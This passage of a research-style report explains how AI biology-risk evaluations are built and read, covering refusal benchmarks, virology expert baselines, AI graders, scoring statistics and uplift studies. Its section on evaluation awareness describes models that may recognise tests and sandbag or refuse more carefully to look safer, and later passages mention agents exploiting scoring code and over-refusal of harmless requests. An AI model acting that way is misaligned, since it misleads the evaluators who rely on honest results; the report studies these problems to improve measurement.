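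RefusalBench controls the wording more tightly. Weidener and colleagues wrote 47 sets of three requests for the same protein-design task, changing only whether the protein comes from a human, a more dangerous organism, or a tightly regulated pathogen or a toxin. Across the 19 models, refusal rates on the same prompts ranged from 0.1% to 94.6%. Nearly all of Anthropic's refusals came with the same standard reason, which suggested to Weidener and colleagues that they came from the route by which users reach the model and not from its weights.

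They argue that a model's overall refusal rate is a poor measure of its safety. They suggest measuring how well its refusals separate risky requests from harmless ones, roughly by subtracting the refusal rate for harmless requests from the rate for the riskiest. A system that refuses 60% of both scores zero, while one that refuses 85% of the risky requests and 5% of the harmless ones scores 0.8, even though it refuses less often overall. Grok 4.20 scored highest on this measure, at 0.787, but ranked seventh by refusal rate.

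Refusing a request in the riskiest group isn't always right, because designing a protein that binds to a toxin could be the first step towards an antidote. Counting refusals also misses partial help. Half of the 18 leading models often responded to the riskiest requests with warnings but helped anyway.

BioTIER addresses the problem by specifying in advance which requests a system for the general public should refuse. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes how one developer used its 542 prompts, including 249 about catastrophic harm and 149 about legitimate research that someone could exploit. Three AI models vote on whether each response is a refusal, and the system earns a point if the verdict matches the policy. The developer cautions that a high refusal rate does not measure the harm of turning away legitimate users. SecureBio thinks verified researchers should be able to get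 answers about the exploitable research, so a refusal that earns a point for a public chatbot could be a fault in a product for approved laboratories.

#### Refusals and determined users

In RAND's study *Frontier LLMs can design functional DNA sequences for benchtop synthesis*, four of the eight models refused every request about a viral gene. Two of those four, o3 and Claude Opus 4, also refused about half of the requests about a harmless glowing protein.

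RAND's researchers warned against treating these refusals as effective protection. They had not seriously tried to bypass the refusals, and they thought a person working alongside an agent would be less hindered by them than an agent working alone. Finding out what a determined attacker could obtain requires a safeguard evaluation, in which skilled people try to defeat the protections with a stated amount of time and access.

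### Models that recognise a test

Removing safeguards and improving prompts may not reveal everything a model can do if the model can recognise that it is being tested, an ability called evaluation awareness. The model might deliberately underperform, which researchers call sandbagging. In a safeguard evaluation, it might instead refuse more carefully than it would with a real user, and so appear safer than it is.

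Recent model reports suggest the problem is growing. Anthropic mentioned "concerning hints related to evaluation awareness" in Claude Opus 4.8. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the blogger thezvi quotes OpenAI's finding that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of this awareness than GPT-6 Astra. He adds that the earlier model could already recognise tests without saying so, which means a search of its written reasoning would miss some cases.

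GPT-6.2 Astra also did slightly worse than its predecessor on some of OpenAI's biology tests. thezvi worries that it may have been sandbagging, though he says this comes more from a general concern than from the scores themselves. OpenAI had adjusted the model's refusals of high-risk requests, which might have affected some results, and small declines can happen by chance. SecureBio's own tests found both improvements and declines.

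#### The dip in Claude Opus 4.6's results

A trial of Claude Opus 4.6 shows how hard it can be to tell whether evaluation awareness or something else explains a result. Anthropic asked experts with doctoral-level training to write a detailed laboratory plan for a difficult virology task. Only some had access to the model. Graders gave each plan an overall score and counted its critical failures, out of a possible 18. Anthropic had run the trial with two earlier models, and participants using Opus 4.6 did worse than those who had used its predecessor, Opus 4.5.

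| Model the participants used | Time allowed | Average score | Average critical failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 2 days | 0.50 | 8.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4 days | 0.61 | 5.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 3 days | 0.52 | 6.6 |

Anthropic suggested that the difference in time might explain some of the dip. Both measures improve with each extra day, but three trials are too few to establish a pattern. Anterola and colleagues suggest that the dip may be noise, since the groups were small and the results came without confidence intervals, or that Opus 4.6 may have recognised that it was in a trial and underperformed.

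The participants without AI had the same deadlines as those with it, so their scores provide a partial check on the effect of time. Anterola and colleagues report that participants using Opus 4 scored 1.82 times as high as those without AI, and that participants using Opus 4.5 scored 1.97 times as high. Together with the scores in the table, these ratios imply that the groups without AI scored about 0.27 with two days and 0.31 with four. Two extra days therefore seem to have made little difference to people working without AI, although they may matter more to people using a model.

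Opus 4.6's other biology results don't suggest a general decline. It scored 0.603 on a set of creative biology questions, compared with 0.524 for Opus 4.5, and the two models scored almost the same on the Virology Capabilities Test. In a separate trial of creative work in biology, Anthropic found no significant difference between people using the two models. These results make a real loss of ability less likely, but they don't rule out that Opus 4.6 underperformed in the virology trial alone. No published evidence shows that it recognised that trial, so chance and the shorter deadline are simpler explanations.

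A new trial with enough participants, randomly assigned to Opus 4.5 or Opus 4.6 and given the same amount of time, could show whether the dip was real. If it was, researchers would still have to find out whether the model had held back, perhaps by varying how much the same work looked like a test.

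## Comparing AI with human experts

A human baseline shows how well people do on the tasks that the AI attempts, which helps readers interpret the AI's score. For example, 44% would be a failing score on most exams, but it looks remarkable if specialists average 22% on the same test. The baseline is itself a test result, so it depends on whom the evaluators recruit and the conditions those people work under.

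### Choosing the people and the conditions

"Human level" has no agreed meaning. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), a framework for comparing AI with human abilities, recommends using a representative sample of adults with at least the equivalent of an upper secondary education. That sample would suit a test of everyday reasoning, but most of these adults would be guessing on a virology test, so a model could beat them without knowing much virology.

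*TasteVal* (2026), a test of judgement in AI research, used a much stronger human baseline. It recruited 24 people with research experience directly related to the tasks and paid each to study the field for 4 to 16 hours beforehand. At least two people attempted each task, and the best attempt became the baseline. If every expert had a 40% chance of solving a task, the better of two independent attempts would succeed 64% of the time. A model that solved half the tasks would then beat the average expert but fall short of the baseline.

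A few people can substantially change the average score in a small human baseline. In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (2022), five people took a reading comprehension test without AI. One scored 89% and the other four scored about 49%. The researchers left out the high scorer, apparently a gifted speed-reader, because the study needed participants who lacked a skill the model could supply. Including that person would have raised the average to 57%.

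*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* recommends giving people the same instructions, answer format and tools as the AI. Identical conditions aren't always fair, though. In ABC-Bench, having to write Python code probably held the biologists back. An expert with two minutes and no internet can only show what they remember, so to find out what AI adds to existing resources, evaluators need to give experts internet access and enough time to use it.

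Pay can affect how hard people try. In a pilot for *ChatBench* (2025), which compares people working alone with people using a chatbot, paying for correct answers raised average accuracy on maths questions in 19 of 27 comparisons, though the effect was small. ABC-Bench's experts earned a fixed amount for each task they finished, which gave them more reason to finish than to check their work.

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting chemical and biological evaluations, asks developers to state how many people took part, their qualifications, how they were recruited and what resources they had. It also asks developers to report any differences between the human and AI tests, and to explain why if there is no human baseline. Developers who summarise the human scores with a measure other than the mean should justify it, unless they use the same measure for the model. The mean can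 be well above the median, as on ABC-Bench's fragment task, where the experts' mean was 0.33 and their median was probably close to zero. The *Beam Model Technical Report* compares its model with the median expert on some biology tests and with the mean on another, so "above the experts" does not mean the same thing throughout the report.

### The Virology Capabilities Test

Jasper Götting of SecureBio and colleagues introduced the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) in 2025 to measure how well AI can help with practical virology. Each question describes a laboratory situation, often with an image, and asks what went wrong or what to do next.

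According to SecureBio's *AIs can provide expert-level virology assistance*, 68 experts contributed more than 500 questions from their own laboratory experience. SecureBio recruited virologists with at least one year of graduate-level research experience, and they averaged almost six years. Other experts reviewed and edited each question, and writers and reviewers did not know each other's identities. The team then removed questions that non-experts could answer by searching the web, which left 322 questions, 221 of them with an image. The test excludes general molecular biology and a small amount of virology that the team considered too hazardous.

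In the multiple-response format, each question has four to ten statements. Test-takers get credit only if they select every correct statement and no incorrect ones.

This all-or-nothing scoring makes a low score look worse than it is. Suppose every question had five statements and a person's errors were independent. Someone who judged 74% of the statements correctly would get all five right on only 22% of the questions, and someone who judged 85% correctly would do so on 44%. An expert who scores 22% may be right about most of the statements, and a model with twice that score may be only 11 percentage points more accurate per statement.

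For the human baseline, virologists named their areas of expertise and answered questions chosen to match. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) report in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* that the experts had not seen the questions before and had 15 to 30 minutes for each. The virologists could use any resource except language models and colleagues. Their average score was 22.1%.

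Matching the questions to each expert's specialism favours the experts, since few people know every branch of virology well. It also means the headline scores for experts and models are based on different sets of questions, because the models answered the whole test. SecureBio therefore also compared each model with each expert on the questions the expert answered. The results for Claude, Gemini and o3 in the table date from the test's launch. SecureBio tested GPT-5.5 in April 2026, and its *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* covers a model released that June.

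| Test-taker | VCT score | Share of experts outperformed |
|---|---|---|
| Experts, in their own specialisms | 22.1% | – |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (October 2024 version) | 33.6% | 75% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 37.6% | 81% |
| o3 | 43.8% | 94% |
| GPT-5.5 (pre-release version) | 52.0% | 100% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | about 54% | 100% |

A revised version of the test, released in July 2026, has 279 questions. Reflection, the company that developed Beam, gave 13 open models the 107 questions that don't need an image. The best of them, GLM-5.2, scored 56.4%, while experts averaged 21.1%, so models anyone can download now far outscore the average expert. This doesn't show that GLM-5.2 is better at virology than GPT-5.6 Sol, because GPT-5.6 Sol was tested on a different version that included images.

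### How hard questions lower the baseline

eWeek lists difficulty among VCT's criteria for questions, meaning that a question should require deep knowledge or specialist expertise. Selecting hard questions lowers the experts' scores and can also change whether the experts or the AI score higher.

Suppose virologists face 1,000 problems in their ordinary work. They solve 90% of the 800 easy ones and 20% of the 200 hard ones, or 76% overall. A model solves 80% of the easy problems and 45% of the hard ones, or 73% overall. On a test of only the hard problems, the model would score more than twice as high as the virologists, even though the virologists solve more problems in total.

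VCT's web-search filter may not have had such a large effect. Models probably do well on questions that a non-expert can answer by searching, so putting those questions back would raise both models' and experts' scores. The filter also keeps the focus on what AI adds beyond a search engine. SecureBio says the test covers the problems that virologists think people are most likely to fail at without experienced guidance. Expert advice from an AI could make the most difference on those problems.

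The answer key also affects the baseline. It represents the consensus of a few virologists, so an expert who disagrees with them loses the point even if the expert is right. SecureBio concluded that individual experts were worse than it had anticipated at identifying the consensus, while leading models were surprisingly good at it. It attributes the models' performance to training data that contains the views of many specialists. SecureBio also noticed a few cases in which models consistently disagreed with the key, which led it to ask how to measure progress once expert knowledge is no longer a reliable standard.

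When a developer reports that its model "outperforms experts" on VCT, it is claiming that the model answers difficult written questions correctly more often than a virologist working alone for up to half an hour. An answer is correct only if it selects exactly the statements that a few virologists agreed on.

### What "expert level" can mean

#### Beating the average expert

The easiest claim to support is that a model outperforms the median expert. According to SecureBio, the first model to beat the median virologist on its virology test was Gemini 1.5 Pro, released in February 2024. The claim no longer separates strong models from weaker ones. On SecureBio's Human Pathogen Capabilities Test, which is similar but covers more dangerous viruses, all 13 models in the *Beam Model Technical Report* scored between 48.3% and 61%, compared with an expert reference score of 31%.

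#### Beating the best expert

GPT-5.5 was the second model in SecureBio's tests to outperform every expert who had taken VCT, after Gemini 3.1 Pro. This result is more impressive the more experts took the test. A model that is better than 95% of a profession has a 60% chance of beating everyone in a random sample of 10, but a 13% chance with a sample of 40.

Scores from experts who answer very few questions are also unreliable. SecureBio found that GPT-5.5 outperformed every expert except one on its World Class Biology test, and that expert had answered only two questions. A person who knows a quarter of the answers has a one-in-16 chance of getting both right, so the top human score may be partly luck.

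#### Matching a team

Virologists often ask colleagues for help when an experiment fails, but the VCT baseline did not allow this. In the simplified test with five statements per question, an expert who judges 74% of statements correctly scores 22%. Three such experts voting on each statement would score about 40%, and five would score about 54%, roughly the same as GPT-5.6 Sol. Voting would help real experts less because they share some misconceptions, though discussion might help them more than voting.

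A model could therefore beat every individual expert and still be no better than a small group of them. This difference matters for risk estimates because, in the survey of experts described earlier, matching a top team of virologists was one of the capabilities that raised the median estimate of annual risk. In March 2025, the grant-maker Open Philanthropy recommended $37,000 for a SecureBio study of how a group of experts performs on VCT. Open Philanthropy explains in *SecureBio — AI Benchmark Improvements* that comparing new models with experts working together would help put the models' capabilities in context.

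#### Making a novice perform like an expert

A model's own score can't establish this claim, because a novice has to understand and use the model's advice. Zhang and colleagues tested the claim more directly by having ten people from non-scientific backgrounds, such as English and film, answer questions from VCT and other tests. The participants alternated between using several AI models and using the internet without AI.

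On VCT, the novices scored 27.7% with AI and 5.1% without it, while the experts scored 22.2%. The novices had up to 90 minutes for each question, at least three times as long as the experts had, so their lead with AI may be partly due to the extra time. But the extra time alone helped them little, since they had the same limit without AI. On SecureBio's test of general molecular biology, the experts outscored the novices with AI, 32.5% to 25.3%.

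The AI models often scored higher alone than the novices did with their help, so the novices' final answers did not reflect the models' full ability. VCT also makes the novice's job easier than it would be in a laboratory because, as Cai explains, the test gives the model the necessary information and covers only a single exchange. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), the paper on the wet-lab trial, warns that strong results on knowledge tests may overestimate how much AI helps with physical experiments.

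### Why an imperfect baseline is still useful

o3 scored 43.8%, compared with 22.1% for experts and 5.1% for unaided novices. Without the human scores, a reader could not tell whether o3 was mediocre or the questions were extremely hard. The human scores rule out the possibility that o3 did badly on an easy test.

GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol would still beat the average expert on VCT even if the human baseline were much too low. If virologists with more time, better pay and help from colleagues had scored twice as high, or about 44%, o3 would only have matched them, but GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol would still be ahead. The claim that these models beat the best expert is easier to overturn, because one exceptional virologist could outscore them.

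Ho and Berg thought that models' lead over experts on VCT lent special credibility to the idea that AI could help amateurs, because the questions are difficult and target practical knowledge. They also had doubts about inferring real-world help from multiple-choice tests, which a better human baseline would not remove.

An artificially low expert baseline can make a model look more dangerous than it is, but it matters less when a developer wants to show that a model is weak. A model that scores below experts who were rushed, poorly paid and working alone would probably also score below the same experts at their best.

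## Turning answers into scores

Every result, including a model's lead over experts, depends on how the answers were graded. Besides deciding how to treat refusals, an evaluator has to choose what counts as correct, who or what will grade the answers, and how to combine the grades into one score.

### Four ways to grade

The simplest method is a fixed answer key. In the food-dye example, a program could compare a model's answer with the stored answer "1/1000". It would score the same answer the same way every time, but it might reject equivalent answers such as "0.001" and "a thousand times weaker". Dev, Paskov and colleagues (2026), in *Simpler Is Better for Autograders*, warn that simple matching can fail when the format or phrasing varies. Multiple-choice questions avoid this problem because there is only one way to write "C", but they show the model the right answer among the options.

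A program can also check a file an agent has produced. In *ABC-Bench*, the program checks whether a robot script runs, uses the right ingredients and volumes, and incubates the mixture correctly, so two very different scripts can both pass. But a program checks only what whoever wrote it thought of. If it checked only the volume in each tube, an agent could pass the dilution task by putting the right volume of water in every tube.

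*Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026) lists several ways that grading only the final result can mislead. Scores are too high when agents take shortcuts, exploit the scoring code or get hold of the answers. They are too low when a tool is missing or a rigid scoring rule rejects good work. Evaluators can catch many of these problems by reading the logs of what the agent did to reach its answer.

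An expert can grade an explanation in the model's own words by using a rubric, a list of the points a good answer should contain. A rubric for the dilution might give one point for the volumes, one for mixing each tube before drawing from it, and one for using a clean pipette each time. An expert can also recognise a good method that the rubric's author did not foresee. Dev and colleagues describe human graders as the current gold standard, but add that people make mistakes too and that expert grading is slow and expensive.

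An AI grader is a language model that applies the rubric instead. It costs little and can explain its grades, but it may give higher grades to long answers or answers like its own, and it doesn't always follow the rubric. The wording of its instructions also affects its grades. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026), an account of agent tests on fraud, data leaks and cybersecurity, describes a grader whose instructions listed only the ways an agent could fail. The grader flagged some successful outcomes as failures, so the evaluators rewrote the instructions to define both a pass and a fail.

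### RAND's automated grader

*Automated Grading for Efficiently Evaluating the Dual-Use Biological Capabilities* (Persaud, Lee and colleagues, 2025) introduced an AI grader for laboratory instructions. The RAND team used it to assess 11 language models on common laboratory techniques, and GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus scored highest. Preliminary tests suggested that the grader applied the team's rubrics as well as human experts did.

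Persaud and colleagues said a firm conclusion would need a more rigorous study of the grader's accuracy. They also wanted to cover more techniques and threat models, and to solve some problems with the rubrics, including how to handle the order of steps. An answer can contain every step in a rubric and still be useless if two are in the wrong order, as in a dilution plan that draws liquid from a tube before mixing it.

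Dev and colleagues, also at RAND, later tested several AI graders on 48 questions and answers from that project. Three biologists with doctorates had graded each answer using rubrics with one to 22 items, and the researchers treated the average of the three grades as the correct grade. The table shows how far other graders were from that average, as a percentage of the scoring scale. On a ten-point question, an error of 12% is 1.2 points.

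| Grader | Average error, whole rubric at once | Average error, one rubric item at a time |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 12.0% | 14.4% |
| GPT-4o | 13.1% | 14.6% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 15.2% | 13.6% |
| GPT-4o mini | 17.5% | 14.8% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 26.3% | 15.5% |
| People without expertise | 18.7% | – |

When AI graders received the whole rubric at once, the worst grader's average error was more than twice the best one's. A reader therefore learns little from the phrase "graded by AI" unless the report also specifies the grader and the method. More elaborate methods, such as having an AI rewrite the rubric first, did not consistently improve grading.

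The non-experts were three research assistants who had taken at most introductory college biology. GPT-4.1 was more accurate than them, but its lead shrank to 1.5 percentage points and was no longer statistically significant after adjusting for differences between graders. GPT-4.1 was also more than a thousand times cheaper.

Matching three novices is a much weaker result than matching experts. To judge whether GPT-4.1 grades like an expert, a reader would need to know how far a single biologist's scores typically fall from the average of all three. If that gap is also about 12%, GPT-4.1 is doing as well as could be expected, but if it is 3%, GPT-4.1 is much further from the average than a biologist is.

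The answers came from Mistral-7B, a small early model. A grader that detects a weak model's obvious mistakes may miss subtler ones in a strong model's answers, and strong models are the ones whose risk is in question. Dev and colleagues urge benchmark developers to check their AI graders against experts in the field before using them. They also suspect that some of the remaining error comes from wrong expert grades and ambiguous questions. If so, these 48 questions could not be used to identify a better grader.

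### How grading mistakes distort a score

A grader that is usually right can still produce a misleading score. Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions and gets 100 right, and the grader judges both right and wrong answers correctly 90% of the time. The grader passes 90 of the 100 right answers, but it also passes 90 of the 900 wrong ones. The reported score is 18% instead of the true 10%, and half of the answers that passed are wrong.

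The same grader makes strong models look weaker than they are. If a model gets 900 of the 1,000 questions right, the grader passes 810 of those answers and 10 of the 100 wrong ones, for a score of 82% instead of 90%. A developer with a capability threshold of 85% would wrongly conclude that the model had not reached it.

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend a standard correction:

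true score = (reported score − w) / (r − w)

Here r is the share of right answers that the grader passes, and w is the share of wrong answers that it passes. In the first example, (0.18 − 0.10) / (0.90 − 0.10) gives 0.10, the true rate.

To estimate r and w, people have to check a sample of the grader's verdicts. Lee, Zeng and colleagues give an example in which a grader passes 90% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones, so a model that got everything wrong would score 30% on average. If a model scores 30%, evaluators would need about 200 human-checked answers to get a confidence interval less than 10 percentage points wide, even with an unlimited number of test questions. They would need fewer if they chose a better mix of right and wrong answers to check.

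A grader's error rates can also differ between models. Suppose Model A is right 40% of the time and Model B 42%. The grader passes 90% of right answers from both, but A writes more persuasively, so the grader passes 20% of its wrong answers and only 10% of B's. Model A's reported score is 48% and B's is about 44%, which reverses their true order. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) gives a similar warning about nearly tied models. It recommends that evaluators state whether they measured the grader's errors separately for each model and justify any use of one set of error rates for all models.

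### Combining steps and attempts

Suppose a task has five steps, and an agent completes each one 90% of the time. With partial credit for each step, its average score is 90%. If only completed tasks count, its score is 59% (0.9⁵), assuming errors at different steps are independent. If all the errors happened together, in one attempt out of ten, the agent would complete the task in 90% of its attempts. An agent that always failed only the third step would score 80% with partial credit and 0% if only completed tasks count.

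The number of attempts can affect the score even more. An agent with a 20% chance of success on each attempt at a task has an 89% chance of succeeding at least once in ten independent attempts (1 − 0.8¹⁰). But an agent that always succeeds on two tasks out of ten and never on the other eight also averages 20%, and extra attempts would not help it. A reader needs the results for each task to tell these agents apart.

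Extra attempts help less if the user misjudges some of the results. Suppose 20 out of 100 attempts give good results, and the user judges each result correctly 90% of the time, whether it is good or bad. Then 18 of the 20 good results and 8 of the 80 bad ones look good to the user, so the first result that looks good has a 69% chance of being good (18 out of 26). A user who can't tell good results from bad ones has only a 20% chance with any result they pick.

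The best scoring rule therefore depends on the threat model. Suppose an agent attempts the five-step task ten times. It completes all five steps in two attempts, four steps in six attempts, and two steps in the other two.

| Scoring rule | Result | Threat model it suits |
|---|---|---|
| Partial credit, averaged over ten attempts | 76% | A skilled user who can correct or supply the missing steps |
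| All steps required, averaged over ten attempts | 20% | A novice who gets one attempt and can't check or repair it |
| All steps required, best of ten attempts | Success | A persistent user who can recognise a success and afford the failures |

Partial credit usually treats every step as equally important, which may be wrong even for the skilled user. If the agent misses the one step that the user can't do either, a score of 76% is far too high.

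Best-of-many scoring is the cautious choice when a developer wants to rule out a capability, but it can exaggerate how useful an agent is when failures waste a lot of time or resources. Running a computer program ten times may take little time or money, while ten attempts at a laboratory procedure could take months and use up materials that are hard to replace.

### Few tasks and few runs

A score from a small test is a rough estimate. If a model answers 60% of 50 questions correctly, a 95% confidence interval runs from about 46% to 74%. With 1,000 questions, it would run from about 57% to 63%. Both intervals depend on the assumption that the questions are a random sample of those the evaluator might have asked, which is seldom quite true.

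Having few attempts is especially a problem when an evaluator wants to show that an agent can't do something. An agent that fails ten times out of ten might still have a success rate of about 26%, since at that rate it would fail all ten attempts 5% of the time. Ten more attempts at that rate would have a 95% chance of including at least one success. To show with the same confidence that the success rate is below 1%, an evaluator would need about 300 attempts without a success.

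Perfect results are uncertain for the same reason. Each of the two perfect averages on ABC-Bench's robot task came from ten runs, so each is compatible with a model that writes a perfect script only 74% of the time.

Repeating a task doesn't make up for having few tasks. Someone who ran ABC-Bench's three tasks a thousand times each would know precisely how well a model does on those three, but would learn little about a fourth. ABC-Bench's confidence intervals describe the variation between runs, so a narrow interval doesn't mean the model would do equally well on other biological tasks. A confidence interval can also cover variation from the choice of questions, inconsistent verdicts from an AI grader, or the sample that people used to check the grader. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* advises evaluators to state which of these sources their intervals cover.

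### Faulty answer keys and leaked questions

Adding questions reduces chance variation in scores, but it doesn't correct mistakes in the answer key. If the key is wrong on 10% of questions, a model that answers every question correctly will score 90%. A model that scores 97% on this test must have matched some of the key's mistakes, which suggests that it learned the same misconceptions as the question writers or was exposed to the key.

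Contamination occurs when a model has seen the test questions or their answers before the test, usually in its training data. Suppose a model would normally answer 50% of a test correctly, but it has memorised the answers to a fifth of the questions. It will score 60% (all of the memorised questions and half of the rest), and readers can't tell from the score alone that ten of those percentage points came from memory.

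SecureBio takes several precautions against leaks. It keeps a holdout set of tasks that it shares with nobody outside, and regularly compares models' scores on these with their scores on the other tasks. It also adds canary strings to its tests, which are distinctive pieces of text that make leaks easier to detect. When it runs private tests for developers, SecureBio withholds the solutions and reports only summary results so that developers can't improve their models on particular tasks. It also forbids them to train on any part of its tests.

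A holdout set can detect a large leak more easily than a small one. In the example, the model's expected score is 60% on the shared questions and 50% on the holdout set. If the holdout set had only 50 questions, the model's score on it could easily be ten points off by chance, so the evaluator could not be confident that anything had leaked.

Keeping an answer key secret also prevents outside experts from finding mistakes in it. Publishing a few questions and answers would let outsiders judge how well they are written, but those questions would no longer be safe to use in the test.

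### Saturation and item response theory

Even a test with a perfect answer key and no leaks eventually becomes saturated, meaning that strong models score too high for the test to distinguish between them. In mid-2025, Ho and Berg found that every publicly described benchmark of biological risk had rapidly saturated, including those designed to measure practical laboratory skills.

Item response theory is a statistical method for working out how much each question contributes to a test. According to a blog post titled *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, it is the preferred method for some high-stakes university admissions tests. A common version uses this formula:

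P = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

- P is the probability that a particular model answers a particular question (or "item") correctly.
- θ, the Greek letter theta, is the model's ability.
- b is the question's difficulty. When a model's ability equals the difficulty, P is 50%.
- a is the question's discrimination, which measures how sharply P rises as ability increases.
- exp(x) means e raised to the power x, where e is about 2.718.

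Researchers start with a record of which models answered which questions correctly, then compute the model abilities, question difficulties and question discriminations that best fit that record. The scale has no natural units, so an ability of 2 is meaningful only relative to the other models and questions.

The table applies the formula to three invented questions. The easy question has a = 2 and b = −2, the hard one has a = 2 and b = 2, and the blurry one has a = 0.3 and b = 2.

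| Model's ability (θ) | Easy question | Hard question | Blurry question |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 98% | 2% | 35% |
| 2 | Nearly 100% | 50% | 50% |
| 4 | Nearly 100% | 98% | 65% |

The easy question can't separate these models because they all get it right. The hard question separates them very well, but it would stop being useful for models with abilities above 4. The blurry question is as difficult as the hard one, but a correct answer to it is weak evidence of ability, perhaps because the wording is ambiguous or the answer depends on trivia.

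Suppose a test has 90 of the easy questions and 10 of the hard ones. When a developer replaces a model of ability 0 with one of ability 2, the total score rises only from about 89% to 95%. Someone who saw only the totals might conclude that progress had nearly stopped, although the success rate on the hard questions had risen from 2% to 50%.

*Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI* (Ellison, Lee and colleagues, RAND, August 2026) found this sort of pattern in real biology tests. The study used item response theory to examine what benchmark results reveal about new AI capabilities. Many tasks no longer provided useful information, but a group of harder tasks still separated the models. Recent gains were concentrated in difficult tasks thought to be relevant to real-world risks.

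A nearly flat total on an old benchmark is therefore poor evidence that models have stopped improving in ways that matter for safety. But the link between the difficult tasks and real-world risk is theoretical. Item response theory classes a task as difficult because models fail it, and they might fail because it requires rare expertise, its instructions are confusing or its answer key is wrong. Discrimination, which measures how well a question separates strong models from weak ones, helps to identify faulty questions. If strong models fail a question more often than weak ones, an expert should check the answer key.

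#### Shorter tests and several abilities

Item response theory can also make tests shorter. In *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026) applied it to the results of 192 language models on eight safety benchmarks. For several of the benchmarks, about ten questions were enough to estimate the full score if each question was chosen based on the model's earlier answers. This reduced the amount of testing by 97–99%. With so few questions, though, one leaked question or one mistake in the answer key would affect the score much more.

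The method can also reveal some deliberate underperformance. A model that fails easy questions but passes hard ones doesn't fit the expected pattern, so an evaluator would have reason to investigate. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues claim to detect only "naive sandbagging". A model that failed only the hard questions would look like an honest but weaker model.

The formula assumes that a single ability explains all of a model's answers, but some tests depend on several. Ai2, a non-profit AI research institute, used a method called BenchMIRT to examine what benchmarks measure. It found that scores on WMDP, the hazardous-knowledge quiz, were more closely associated with general reasoning than with safety. Persaud and colleagues likewise found that models with better general reasoning did better on their biology benchmark. A new model's higher biology score may therefore come from better general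 reasoning rather than new biological knowledge. The improvement could still matter for risk, but removing biology papers from the training data might do less to reverse it.

Readers also need to check whether a higher score means more or less capability. Ai2's analysis gave models credit for refusing a WMDP question or getting it wrong, so better reasoning was associated with lower scores. Most capability reports give credit for correct answers instead.

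### Answer keys beyond what experts know

When a test becomes saturated, evaluators usually write harder questions, but someone has to know the answers. Seth Donoughe, who co-created ABC-Bench and led SecureBio's AI group, argues in *When AI outgrows our best scientists* that this approach will fail once AI outperforms the most capable scientists. Experts will then be unable to write reliable answer keys, he says, and tests based on their knowledge will no longer measure improvement.

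Questions from narrow specialists can postpone the problem. Experts score under 15% on SecureBio's World Class Biology test, often because the answers depend on insights that are unpublished or hard to find. Each question needs only one specialist who knows the answer, but a second person who can check it may be hard to find. Donoughe adds that scientists tend to overestimate how much they agree, even on topics that seem uncontroversial, so some answer keys may already be less reliable than their writers believe.

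He proposes setting tasks that people can't do but can check afterwards. For example, an AI might predict the result of an original experiment, which scientists would then run to check the prediction. SecureBio is working on such tests, and Donoughe calls the early results promising. OpenAI's Bio-Probe, described earlier, works in a similar way with 21 unpublished results.

Experimental results have their own weaknesses as an answer key. If each of 21 results gave one yes-or-no question, someone who guessed at random would have about a one-in-five chance of getting at least 13 right. New experiments cost money and take time, so evaluators can't quickly add hundreds more. An experiment can also give the wrong answer because of a contaminated sample or chance, and some outcomes may be impossible to predict from the information available. Evaluators would then not know what score the best possible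 forecaster should get.

Donoughe's proposal also doesn't work for new ideas, theories, research directions or matters of judgement, which Donoughe considers the most consequential part of science. It may take years to find out whether an idea was good, and even then the evidence may be scattered. If an expert or an AI graded such work today, the score would show only whether the grader liked the idea.

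## Measuring how much AI helps people

Uplift studies compare people who have AI with people who don't. The same person can't attempt a task for the first time both with and without AI, so researchers usually assign people to the two groups at random. Random assignment makes the groups similar on average in everything else, such as talent and motivation. With enough people, a large difference in the groups' results is probably due to the AI.

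Organisations use the word "uplift" in different ways. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) notes that RAND has used it for any improvement in human performance from AI, while the British institute has used it for the help bad actors could get with harmful tasks. OpenAI has used it for changes between versions of a model. The guidelines recommend that researchers state who took part, what AI they could use, how much the outcome changed, what the comparison was and how long the study lasted. A claim that can't be stated this way probably goes further than the study does.

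### The choices in an uplift study

Suppose researchers want to know whether a chatbot helps beginners make the food-dye dilution accurately. They first have to decide who counts as a beginner. Nearly all chemistry students might succeed without AI, which would leave little room for it to help. People who have never held a pipette have more room to improve, but they may not know what to ask the chatbot.

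Training participants also affects what a study measures. If only the AI group had a lesson on using chatbots in a laboratory, the study would measure the combined effect of the lesson and the chatbot. Without a lesson for either group, it might measure how well people use an unfamiliar product.

It is difficult to keep the control group, the participants who are meant to work without AI, from using it. *STREAM (ChemBio)* warns that search engines now include AI, that participants can consult a chatbot after hours, and that those who know each other may share information. If AI raises the success rate from 10% to 20%, but a fifth of the control group secretly uses it, the control group's rate will be 12%, and the measured benefit will be 8 percentage points instead of 10.

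A study's time limit can hide a benefit from AI. In ten minutes, perhaps nobody could finish a dilution, and in a month nearly everybody could, so in both cases the groups with and without a chatbot would look alike. Researchers also have to choose what to measure. They could count accurate dilutions, measure how long people take, or ask an expert to grade written plans. A chatbot might greatly improve the plans without improving the dilutions.

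An analysis plan, written before anyone sees the results, specifies the main outcome and the statistical test. By convention, a result is statistically significant if chance alone would produce one at least as extreme less than 5% of the time. If AI made no difference and the researchers tested 20 unrelated outcomes, they would have a 64% chance of finding at least one significant result. Without a plan, they could report only the significant results.

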